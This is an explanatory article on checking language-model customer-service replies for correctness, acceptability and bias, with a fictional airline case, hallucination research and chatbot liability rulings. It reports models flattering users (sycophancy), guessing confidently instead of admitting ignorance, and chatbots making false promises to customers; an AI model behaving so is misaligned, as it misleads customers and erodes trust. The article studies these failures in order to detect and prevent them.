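# Checking language model replies to customers for correctness, acceptability and bias

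## How a language model answers a customer, and what there is to check

Many companies now use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to answer customers' questions about refunds, bills, orders and faults. The customer asks by chat or email, and the model writes a reply that goes either straight to the customer or to an employee who reads it first. Checking these replies means finding out whether they are true and follow the company's rules, whether they are fit to send, and whether some customers get worse replies than others.

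The practice is growing fast from a fairly low base. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past year, up from 6.1% two years earlier. Of those, 28.2% had virtual agents or chatbots, which is about one in twenty of all businesses. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, the share is closer to one in seven. These figures are a rough guide, because some of the chatbots are probably older scripted programs without a language model. Finance is well ahead. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 27% of responding firms had fully deployed AI customer support and another 46% were piloting or developing it. However, more than half of the sample were young technology firms, which adopt such systems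 more readily than banks do.

### From the customer's message to the reply

A fictional airline sells a bereavement fare, 20% below the standard fare, to people who fly because a relative has died. Passengers must request it before they travel. A customer writes that she flew to her father's funeral last week and paid full price, and asks whether she can still get the reduction.

The model on its own has no reliable information about this airline's fares and none at all about this customer. So another program assembles a package of text and gives it to the model to use in writing the reply. The package includes the company's instructions, which are the same for every customer. At the bank Nubank, these instructions cover the model's role, the house style and the legal limits, followed by step-by-step procedures adapted from the ones human staff follow, templates for common answers, and a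 description of each tool the model may use (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). A tool is ordinary software that the model can call on, for instance to find out where a parcel is.

The airline keeps a knowledge base, a collection of company documents on subjects such as fares, baggage and refunds. A search program next fetches the passages that seem relevant to the customer's message and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search can have several steps. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service bot in which one search matches words against a stock of frequently asked questions, two more compare numerical representations of meaning, a formula merges the three ranked lists, and another model reorders the result. Errors can start during the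 search, before the model writes anything. In a test of 309 queries, the right entry was in the top 50 for 96.76% of them, but the reordering model, before the team retrained it, put the right entry first for only 56.31%. A model given the wrong passage can write a fluent answer to a slightly different question.

RAG also does not confine a model to the documents it receives. GOV.UK Chat, a tool in the UK government's app, is designed to answer only from GOV.UK pages. The official description, *GOV.UK Chat*, states that the model is instructed to ignore its earlier training data. This instruction is part of the model's input, and the model may not follow it perfectly. The user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat*, therefore advises double-checking the answers.

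Documents don't show what this customer paid or when she flew, so the system looks up her record. At Nubank, the assistant that handles questions about undelivered bank cards has one tool for fetching the customer's profile, another for checking the delivery, and a third for ordering a replacement card. Unlike the other two, the replacement tool changes something outside the conversation. Nubank's first version of this assistant could only search the knowledge base or pass the customer to a person. Later versions added the lookups, card replacement and better procedures, and the gains reached 37 points on the bank's customer-satisfaction score and 29 points on the share of customers who needed no employee. Once a model can act, its replies also contain statements about what it has done, and those need checking too.

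The model now writes its draft. One or more checkers may examine it. A checker is any program or model that reads a reply or a proposed action and passes, flags or blocks it. The system then sends the reply, asks the customer for a missing detail, or escalates, which means handing the conversation to an employee. Wu and colleagues leave this choice largely to the model, but ordinary code limits how many times it may ask for clarification and governs when a person takes over. Nubank's assistant escalates when the conversation falls outside its written procedures, when it cannot get the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its proposed answer.

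Some companies have the model help an employee instead of replying to the customer directly. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Airbnb. A model reads support cases with personal details removed and writes guidance for the employee handling each one, with up to fifteen quotations from company articles as evidence. A small program rejects any quotation that does not appear word for word in the article it cites, and a person reviews every case. The system takes about 90 seconds per case, which may be acceptable to an employee but is probably too slow for a customer in a chat window. An employee who notices a bad draft can discard it, but when a system replies directly, any error the automatic checks miss reaches the customer.

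### The airline's reply, and three questions about it

Suppose the airline's system sends its replies directly, and the customer receives this:

1. I am sorry for your loss.
2. Our bereavement fare is 20% below the standard fare.
3. You can claim it up to 90 days after you fly.
4. I have opened a claim for you.
5. You will have the money by Friday.

The reply reads well, and a person who didn't know the airline's rules would find nothing wrong with it. The condolence in sentence 1 contains nothing to verify. The 20% in sentence 2 matches the knowledge base. The 90 days in sentence 3 contradict the rule that passengers must ask before they travel. Any evidence that a claim was opened (sentence 4) would be in the log of what the system did, not in the fare documents. The promise of money by Friday has no source in the documents or the customer's record.

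To be correct, a reply has to get the facts right, follow the company rules (the written conditions on what staff or software may promise or do for a customer), and make only accurate statements about what the system did. A single sentence can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, if the log shows that the system opened a claim, sentence 4 is true, but opening the claim broke the airline's rules, which do not allow a claim after the flight.

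Acceptability means whether a reply is fit to send, regardless of whether it is true. Insults and slurs are unacceptable, but for most companies the more common problem is probably tone, such as a cheerful reply to a customer whose father has just died. A reply is also unacceptable if it gives advice on a subject the company must not advise on. If a customer asks whether she is fit to fly on her new heart medication, the airline does not want its model to answer, even if the answer would be good.

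Bias here means that the system works less well for one group of customers than for another, which researchers call a quality-of-service harm. For example, a customer who writes in halting English might get a shorter reply that leaves out the complaints procedure. A checker who read only her reply would not discover this, since each sentence in it may be accurate and polite. Finding it requires comparing replies, usually with a paired test, in which the tester sends two versions of the same request that differ only in a sign of who the customer is.

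A good result on one of these questions is no evidence about the other two. The airline's reply is kind, and it is even-handed if every bereaved passenger gets the same five sentences, but the deadline it gives is false. The reply "No, you had to ask before you flew" would have been correct but cold. Two passengers could each get a true and courteous refusal and still be treated unequally, if only one of them hears that she can appeal.

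### Supported and true

To check whether a reply is correct, one has to break it into claims, single statements that can be true or false, and compare each with a source. In *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) did this sentence by sentence for replies to customers of a bank, a credit union, a telecoms company and a cryptocurrency software firm. Their annotators marked each sentence as supported, unsupported or containing nothing to verify. About half of the roughly 1,600 sentences had nothing to verify, such as greetings, questions and offers to look into things. An unsupported claim can closely resemble the source. In one of their constructed examples, the company document gives a typical rate of 5.5% for a 30-year mortgage, and the reply offers the customer a car loan "as low as 5.5%".

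Here, a claim is supported if the retrieved passages or the customer's record back it up. Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately judged claims against the retrieved text rather than absolute truth, and most automatic checks do the same because that text is what the program has available. The drawback is that a claim can be supported but false, or true but unsupported.

A supported claim is false when its source is wrong. If the airline had cut its discount to 15% last month and nobody had updated the page in the knowledge base, sentence 2 would mislead the customer, and comparing it with that page would not reveal the error.

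A true claim is unsupported when the search misses the passage that would back it up, or when no such passage exists. Results from the Airbnb system give some idea of how often this happens. Bako and colleagues had a language model compare the system's guidance with guidance that specialists had already approved, and it rated the two equivalent in 131 of 132 cases. It rated the quoted evidence alone as enough to reconstruct the approved guidance in only 110. So in at least 21 cases the guidance was rated equivalent but the quoted evidence was rated insufficient. Bako and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the company's articles. A checker that required full quoted support would have blocked the guidance in all of those cases.

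The pages that the search retrieves also determine how serious an error looks. If the system retrieves the page on the size of the discount but not the page on when to request it, a checker can see that nothing supports the 90 days in sentence 3, but not that they contradict the rules. People in the field often define a hallucination as a claim stated as fact that no source available to the system supports, and this limit on checking is one reason to do so. *About GOV.UK Chat* uses the word more simply, for false information that an AI tool gives with confidence. Under the first, narrower definition, repeating an out-of-date page is an error but not a hallucination, and the remedy is to fix the page.

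### How often a checker is right

A checker can fail by letting a bad reply through or by flagging a good one, which is a false alarm. Its recall is the share of bad replies that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged replies that are bad.

Suppose the airline's system writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are bad. A checker flags 80 replies, and 40 of those are bad. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Ten bad replies go out to customers, and the checker holds up 40 good ones.

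Precision depends heavily on how common bad replies are, which is easy to forget when reading a vendor's test results. Suppose the airline tidies up its documents and only 5 replies in 1,000 are bad. The same checker still catches 80% of the bad replies and stops about 4% of the good ones, so it flags 4 bad replies and about 42 good ones. Its precision has dropped from 50% to about 9%.

Plain accuracy, the share of replies that a checker classifies correctly, is worse than either as a guide. With 50 bad replies in 1,000, a checker that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Gupta and colleagues met a case of this at Nubank. For one of their automatic checks, giving the same verdict every time would have been right on 78% of the test examples, and a language model with a short hand-written prompt managed 69%. (The team had only 90 labelled examples for that check, so the exact numbers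 are soft.)

Most checkers can be made stricter or laxer, and a stricter setting catches more bad replies but also flags more good ones. How strict to be depends on what happens to a flagged reply. If it goes to an employee, a false alarm makes the customer wait and takes a few minutes of the employee's time, which seems minor compared with a false promise about a refund. If the system blocks the reply, a false alarm leaves a customer with a reasonable question without an answer.

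### When the checks run

A check that runs before each reply is sent must finish within seconds and usually covers one conversation. Tests before release can take days and compare thousands of replies, so paired tests mostly belong at that stage. At Nubank, a new version must do at least as well as the current one on such tests before it answers any customers, and it then starts with 1–5% of conversations.

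Tests before release cover only the questions someone thought to include, so companies also review real conversations. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team combines automated tests against known good answers with expert reading of conversation logs. Wu and colleagues reviewed a sample of sessions after launch and found 89.52% of them accurate, which leaves about one in ten with something wrong. The older system, which had retrieval but none of the added rules, was accurate in 79.00% of sessions.

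| Check | What it reads | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims against sources | The reply, the fetched passages, the customer's record | Before sending |
| Promises against company rules | The reply and the written rules | Before sending |
| Statements about actions | The reply and the system's log | Before sending |
| Offence, tone and barred subjects | The customer's message and the reply | Before sending |
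| Employee review | The draft and its evidence | Before sending |
| Test questions with known good answers | Replies from the new version | Before release |
| Paired tests for bias | Replies to matched requests | Before release |
| Review of conversation logs | A sample of real conversations | After sending |

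## Why errors in these replies are hard to see

In the airline's reply, the false deadline is written in the same plain, courteous English as the true discount. A popular explanation, part of which is now out of date, is that a language model follows patterns in text and does not reason, so it cannot tell true sentences from false ones. The rest of that explanation still explains much of why replies are hard to check.

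### Patterns and reasoning

The best-known statement of the view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using statistics about how those forms combine, without reference to meaning. The paper calls this a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). It argues, as Bender also does in lecture slides, that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to what the words are about.

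People often repeat a stronger version of this claim, that a model can only recombine what it has seen and can't work anything out. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot". She says she was trying to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text.

The stronger version no longer fits the evidence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and after several independent checks Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann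 Hypothesis* (November 2026). Within days Anthropic and OpenAI also released model-written proofs, with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computation that had been open since the 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Because both problems had been open, the training data held no proof to copy, and a step that merely sounds right does not pass Lean's checks.

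I don't think an airline needs to settle whether such a model means anything by its words, because the airline would have the same problem even if the model reasoned perfectly.

Nobody can deduce a company's refund deadline from general knowledge. An airline could sensibly accept or refuse bereavement claims made after the flight, and this one chose to refuse them. If the search misses the page with that rule, the model lacks the fact it needs to answer. The only way to check "You can claim it up to 90 days after you fly" is to look up the rule, whereas a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof from its steps alone.

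The model can produce that sentence anyway, because it generates a likely continuation of the text it is given, and a likely sentence reads the same whether or not it is true. Later training can also make the model tend to agree with users and avoid contradicting them, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* calls sycophancy. A grieving customer who asks whether she can still get the reduction is plainly hoping for a yes, and the model may lean towards giving her one.

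### Why training leaves false statements in

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of where plausible falsehoods come from. The account starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The paper shows that even if every statement in this text is true, the model will still write false ones.

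Pretraining trains a model to match the probabilities of real language, not to avoid all errors. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting its training texts.

The proof compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half plausible errors picked at random, and label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. Let E be the number of possible errors and V the number of valid statements. The model labels a statement valid if its probability is above 1/E, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

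error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the pile. If the model labels an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/E, so it writes the error more than 1/E of the time. The same error has a weight of only 1/(2E) in the pile, because all the errors together make up half of it. If the model labels a true statement as invalid, it has given that statement too little probability. A well-calibrated model still puts as much probability below the 1/E threshold as real text has there. The few true statements can account for only a little of that probability (at most V/E), so the rest goes to errors.

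For example, suppose a birthday never appears in the training data and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model labels every date invalid. That label is correct for the wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the pile, so the sorting error is 1/2. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that names a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

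Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities. So the training goal pushes the model towards errors, even when the data is perfect.

Most facts appear in the training data, but not throughout it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing by using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts some corrections, the largest of which is usually (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about half a percentage point for a billion examples.

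The result covers arbitrary facts, those that follow no pattern. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because training texts repeat them so often. The result explains invented references to books and articles less well, since real references also recur in many places and models have still been notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, instead attributes this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

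The airline's rule about asking before travel is an arbitrary fact. It may appear on only one web page, perhaps one that the airline has since changed. Grammar, spelling and politeness, however, recur everywhere, and Kalai and colleagues say that models learn all three patterns with few errors. This largely explains why the bad replies are hard to spot. A reader who looks for clumsy wording as a sign of careless work will find none, because wording is what the model learns best.

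### Why models guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove false statements, and this has removed many of them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

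"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper misprints it as 2.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right then averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. Under the usual scoring, which has no penalty, the same guess averages 0.6. At 75% confidence, guessing and abstaining both average 0 under the proposed rule.

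The *Nature* version adds an experiment in which Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer 4,326 short factual questions twice. Each model compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed, which is a simple way to measure uncertainty by repeated sampling. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this method for Gemini 3 Pro, because the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. But the model's score with a penalty of one point per error rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which implies that wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, from about 28% to about 9%.

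This shows that common scoring would discourage one useful fix, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from such scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another possible cause, which is that the people whose ratings developers use in training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, training has selected for text that people find convincing, and their impressions are a poor way to check it.

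### Objections

Kalai and colleagues disagree with writers who have concluded that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that their bound applies to pretrained models that are well calibrated, and that a system could avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know". But such a system would leave many of a company's customers without an answer.

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that users would go elsewhere if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. The objection seems weaker for customer service than for a general chatbot, because the airline's system can ask for a missing detail, leave out the deadline, or pass the conversation to an employee. But if it passed 30% of conversations to employees, much of the saving would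 disappear.

Letting the model search for what it never learned reduces hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues accept, but guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, but a company can state one in the instructions that accompany every message. An airline that loses nine times as much from a false promise as it gains from a correct answer should set the threshold t at 0.9. The model may not comply, though. When the questions in the *Nature* experiment stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

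Their framework also leaves out errors that depend on something outside the conversation. In one of their examples, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or the answer shows the mistake. Similarly, a bereaved passenger who writes "my flight" may have flown with a partner airline that has its own rules.

### How often models go beyond a source they have in front of them

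A company that uses RAG gives the model documents, so figures from tests that also provide documents are more relevant. These figures vary greatly from test to test.

Vectara, which sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, has models summarise articles and counts the summaries its own detector marks as unfaithful. On its older set of short articles, the six best models in August 2025 had rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. Around November 2025 it moved to a set of more than 7,700 articles, many of them technical and some far longer. The lowest rate on the new set was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, then new, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

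These rates also depend on the detector. Vectara reports that its commercial detector caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated summaries in one set, whatever the length of the source, so it may have missed up to about a quarter of them. It may also flag harmless additions, such as a well-known fact that the source omits.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Roig, who works for the software vendor Kamiwaza AI, generated documents from a database of made-up facts and asked the models about people and things the documents never mention. Any specific answer had to be invented, so he didn't need a detector. With about 32,000 tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one), the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions. Other strong models were mostly at 5–7%, and the median was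 about 25%.

Models invented more answers when they were given more text. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models Roig tested kept its rate of invented answers below 10%, and the rate for one of them, GLM 4.6, rose from 7% to about 70%. An airline that puts its entire rulebook into the model's input to make sure the right page is there may therefore get more invented answers. Being good at finding facts didn't prevent the problem either. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when a single document held the answer, but invented an answer to 53% of the trap questions.

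The trap-question rate covers only questions that the fetched documents don't answer, so it is not the share of all replies that are wrong. Suppose that 50 of the airline's 1,000 customers ask such a question. A model at Roig's median would invent about 12 answers, and one at 6% would invent 3. In either case, an employee who read a hundred of the 1,000 replies might well see none of the invented answers.

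Evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, is mixed. Most of the models that Vectara singled out for rates above 10% were reasoning models. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reports that reasoning raised the rate on Vectara's test in every model family that offers both modes. However, at least one of its comparisons is between different models, GPT-5.4 without reasoning and GPT-5 with it. In the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, an undated test of 37 models in Chinese, GPT-5 in its thinking mode ranked first at avoiding both false statements and departures from the given text. GPT-5 also wrote the most faithful summaries in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025).

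Part of the conflict may come from the instructions. Vectara's prompt forbids any inference, so a model can lose marks for drawing a correct conclusion from the article. A refund reply requires some inference, because the model has to work out that "before travel" rules out a customer who flew last week. In the summarisation study, methods whose summaries were closer to human-written ones tended to be less faithful to the source, with a correlation of −0.685. So a company that picks a model because its drafts read well could be picking the less accurate one.

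None of these tests used customer-service replies, and none covers the models released in autumn 2026. Wu and colleagues' review of live sessions is closer to the airline's case. It found something wrong in about one in ten sessions, but that figure counts every kind of error. To know its own rate, a company has to test on its own documents and include questions that those documents do not answer.

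### Offensive replies and unequal ones

Offensive replies are hard to catch because they are rare and because whether a reply is offensive depends on context. Models learn politeness well, so an ordinary system will seldom insult anyone. If one reply in 10,000 is offensive, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that there is no problem. When offensive replies are this rare, most of the replies that even a good checker flags will be harmless.

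A reply can be inappropriate even if none of its words are offensive. "Enjoy your trip!" suits a family going on holiday but is a dreadful thing to say to a woman flying to her father's funeral. A checker that reads only the reply can't tell these cases apart, and a list of banned words won't help. A reply that contains a harsh word may also be fit to send, since the model may be quoting a customer's complaint about abuse from a member of staff.

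Bias is even harder to see, because it is a difference between replies. Suppose the airline correctly refuses requests from 100 passengers with English-sounding names and 100 with foreign-sounding names. It tells 70 passengers in the first group that they can appeal, but only 50 in the second. Because both groups include refusals that don't mention an appeal, an employee who read all 200 one at a time might approve every one.

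Comparing two replies is not enough to detect bias either, because a model can answer the same message differently from one time to the next. One passenger may hear about the appeal and another may not, for reasons unrelated to their names. Only the paired test, which compares replies across many matched requests, can separate a steady difference between groups from this variation.

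## Setting the standard that replies are judged by

Two employees of the airline grade its five-sentence reply. Both mark the false deadline in sentence 3 as an error. They disagree about sentence 5, "You will have the money by Friday." One marks it as an error because the date has no source. The other, who used to work in refunds and knows that payments usually take three working days, accepts it as a fair estimate. Their grades differ because the airline has never decided whether its model may promise a payment date.

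Until the airline decides, nobody can say whether a checker is right about sentence 5. If the checker flags the sentence, one employee will see a false alarm, and if it passes the sentence, the other will see a missed bad reply. The airline therefore needs a written standard before it builds or buys any checker.

### What to write down

Company documents often conflict. Suppose the airline's fare page requires passengers to ask before travel, but an old help article still allows claims up to 90 days after the flight. If the search fetches only the help article, a checker will find sentence 3 supported.

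An order of precedence settles such conflicts. The airline might put its conditions of carriage first, then the fare pages, then help articles and reply templates. The booking record comes first for facts about the customer, such as when she flew, and the log comes first for what the system did. A document's rank should count for more than its date, because a help article from last week may be a poor summary of a binding rule from last year. If two documents of equal rank conflict, the model should not choose between them. An employee should answer the customer and report the conflict to whoever looks after the documents.

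A named person has to be responsible for each document and keep it up to date. Each rule also needs a start date and a statement of which event determines whether it applies. If a discount falls from 20% to 15% on 1 March, a passenger who booked in February and flies in April could be due either rate, depending on whether the rule uses the booking date or the flight date.

The standard should also list what the model may promise. The model can usually repeat general facts from the documents, and it can make statements about a customer's case if her record supports them. Promises about the future, such as a refund, an exception or a date, need stricter rules. For sentence 5, the airline could write: "Give a payment date only if the payment record contains one." Under that rule, the sentence is an error regardless of the second employee's experience in refunds. It is also useful to grade each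 sentence separately. Otherwise, one grader will count sentence 5 as a further error and another will treat it as part of the mistake in sentence 3.

Some subjects should always go to an employee. The standard should define them by what the customer mentions, such as an injury, a medical condition or a lawyer, because people disagree about which matters are "sensitive". The airline should also consider how many customers each rule would send to an employee. A rule that covered every bereaved passenger would leave the model with no bereavement claims to answer.

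Rules on tone and equal treatment work better when a grader can see whether a reply follows them. For example, a grader can check a single reply against the rule "every refusal explains how to appeal", but not against "be fair to everyone". Companies can turn some rules into logic that a program applies, but only if the wording is this exact.

### Grading errors by harm

A misspelt form name and a false deadline are both errors, and a plain count treats them alike. The airline could instead grade each error by what might happen to a customer who believes it:

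| Grade | Likely result for a customer who acts on the reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harm | The correct discount |
| 1 | Brief confusion or annoyance | The wrong name for a form |
| 2 | Lost time, or a cost that the airline can easily put right | A payment date with no source |
| 3 | Loss of a large sum, a legal right or health | A false deadline, or medical advice |

The same sentence can do different amounts of harm to different readers. The customer in the example has already flown, so sentence 3 leads her to make a pointless claim and disappoints her. A passenger who has not yet booked might pay full price because of it, expecting a discount that the airline will refuse. To grade consistently, the airline should consider the harm a sentence could plausibly do to anyone who might receive it. By that standard, sentence 3 is a grade 3.

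Wrong refusals need the same treatment as wrong promises but are easier to overlook, because a passenger who believes she has no right to a refund will probably not complain.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline lost a case over a statement very like sentence 3. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, made the decision.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to his screenshot, the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply also linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for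 two one-way tickets and applied for the lower rate on 17 November, but the airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the policy.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summarised this in its own words as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer.

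The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. The duty came from the commercial relationship between airline and customer. On negligence, the tribunal noted that Air Canada had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. It also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

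The tribunal calculated the loss using a bereavement fare of C$380 each way, which an Air Canada employee had quoted to Moffatt by phone. With taxes and charges, the tickets should have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its fares, but never produced the relevant part, and the defence failed.

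Air Canada's staff could have used an order of precedence to tell which page was right, but it would not have defeated Moffatt's claim. Customers cannot see a company's internal ranking of its documents, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another.

The decision has limited force as a precedent, because other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal. Moffatt represented himself, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing. In a message to a law mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The case is also weak evidence about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and the law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The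 conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot was quite possibly an older scripted program.

### Two German rulings from 2026

A German case did involve an AI chatbot. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a company that sells cosmetic treatments. When visitors to its website asked whether its two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot wrongly answered yes. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, compares the ruling with *Moffatt* because both rejected the idea that a chatbot is a third party.

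The company argued that the chatbot had worked only from the company's own web texts and frequently asked questions, which contained no such claim, and that it could not have foreseen the answer. The court replied that the company controlled the chatbot, as the changes it made after the complaint proved. The company had added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter to suppress the German word for a medical specialist.

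The court added that the company would have lost even if the law had required only reasonable precautions. Patients considering surgery were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the company should have made sure before launch that the system answered this question correctly. In practice, this means testing the system on obvious, high-stakes questions before any customer can ask them. The court left open whether a company is also responsible for errors that a customer provokes with a leading question. It allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice.

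LG München I (2026) is a ruling about search rather than customer service. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted two publishing companies an interim injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results. A search for one publisher's shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced a summary that began with "yes" and described dishonest practices. The system had confused the publishers with other businesses, and none of the linked pages connected the two.

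Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, but the court held that the summary was Google's own statement because it reorganised the material and added claims that the linked pages did not contain. The court also found that Google could have checked the summary by comparing it with the pages behind it, which is essentially a test of whether each claim is supported. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google is set to appeal.

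Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a pattern in these two rulings and two from September 2025, in which courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg also dealt with false AI output. He concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for what the system produces. He may be right, but it is too early to treat this as settled law, because the Munich order is provisional and the Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule on the Hamm case.

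As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States. A California law from 2025, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) found no reported chatbot case in South Africa, but they expect courts there to reason much as the Canadian tribunal did.

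### Disclaimers and the duty to check

In all three cases, a careful reader could have found the error with a few clicks, but that did not protect the company. Moffatt had a link to the correct policy, the cosmetic company's website listed its doctors' real qualifications, and Google's summary linked to its sources.

The Hamm court also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots are unreliable. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. The Munich court observed that a summary would lose much of its usefulness if everybody had to verify it. A line such as "AI can make mistakes, please check" therefore probably gives a company little protection. However, none of these courts ruled on a prominent warning beside the false statement, and the Munich court mentioned that nothing marked the summary as unreliable.

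A company can protect customers better by leaving out a doubtful claim than by adding a caveat to it. A customer who reads "You have 90 days, but please check" still has a false deadline if the 90 days is wrong. The company could instead reply "I can't confirm the deadline, so I'm passing this to a colleague", which gives her nothing false to rely on.

How much careful checking helps in court depends on the kind of claim. The Canadian tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so a company with a current standard and records of its tests would at least have some evidence of care. The Munich injunction did not depend on fault, so good checks would have helped Google only by preventing the false summary. DLA Piper reads the Canadian and Hamm decisions as coming close to strict liability, which applies regardless of care.

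The Munich court considered whether a duty to check the content might begin only when somebody reports a problem. It did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the summary with its sources. A company's standard should therefore make someone responsible for checking a disputed reply, correcting it and finding other customers who received the same answer.

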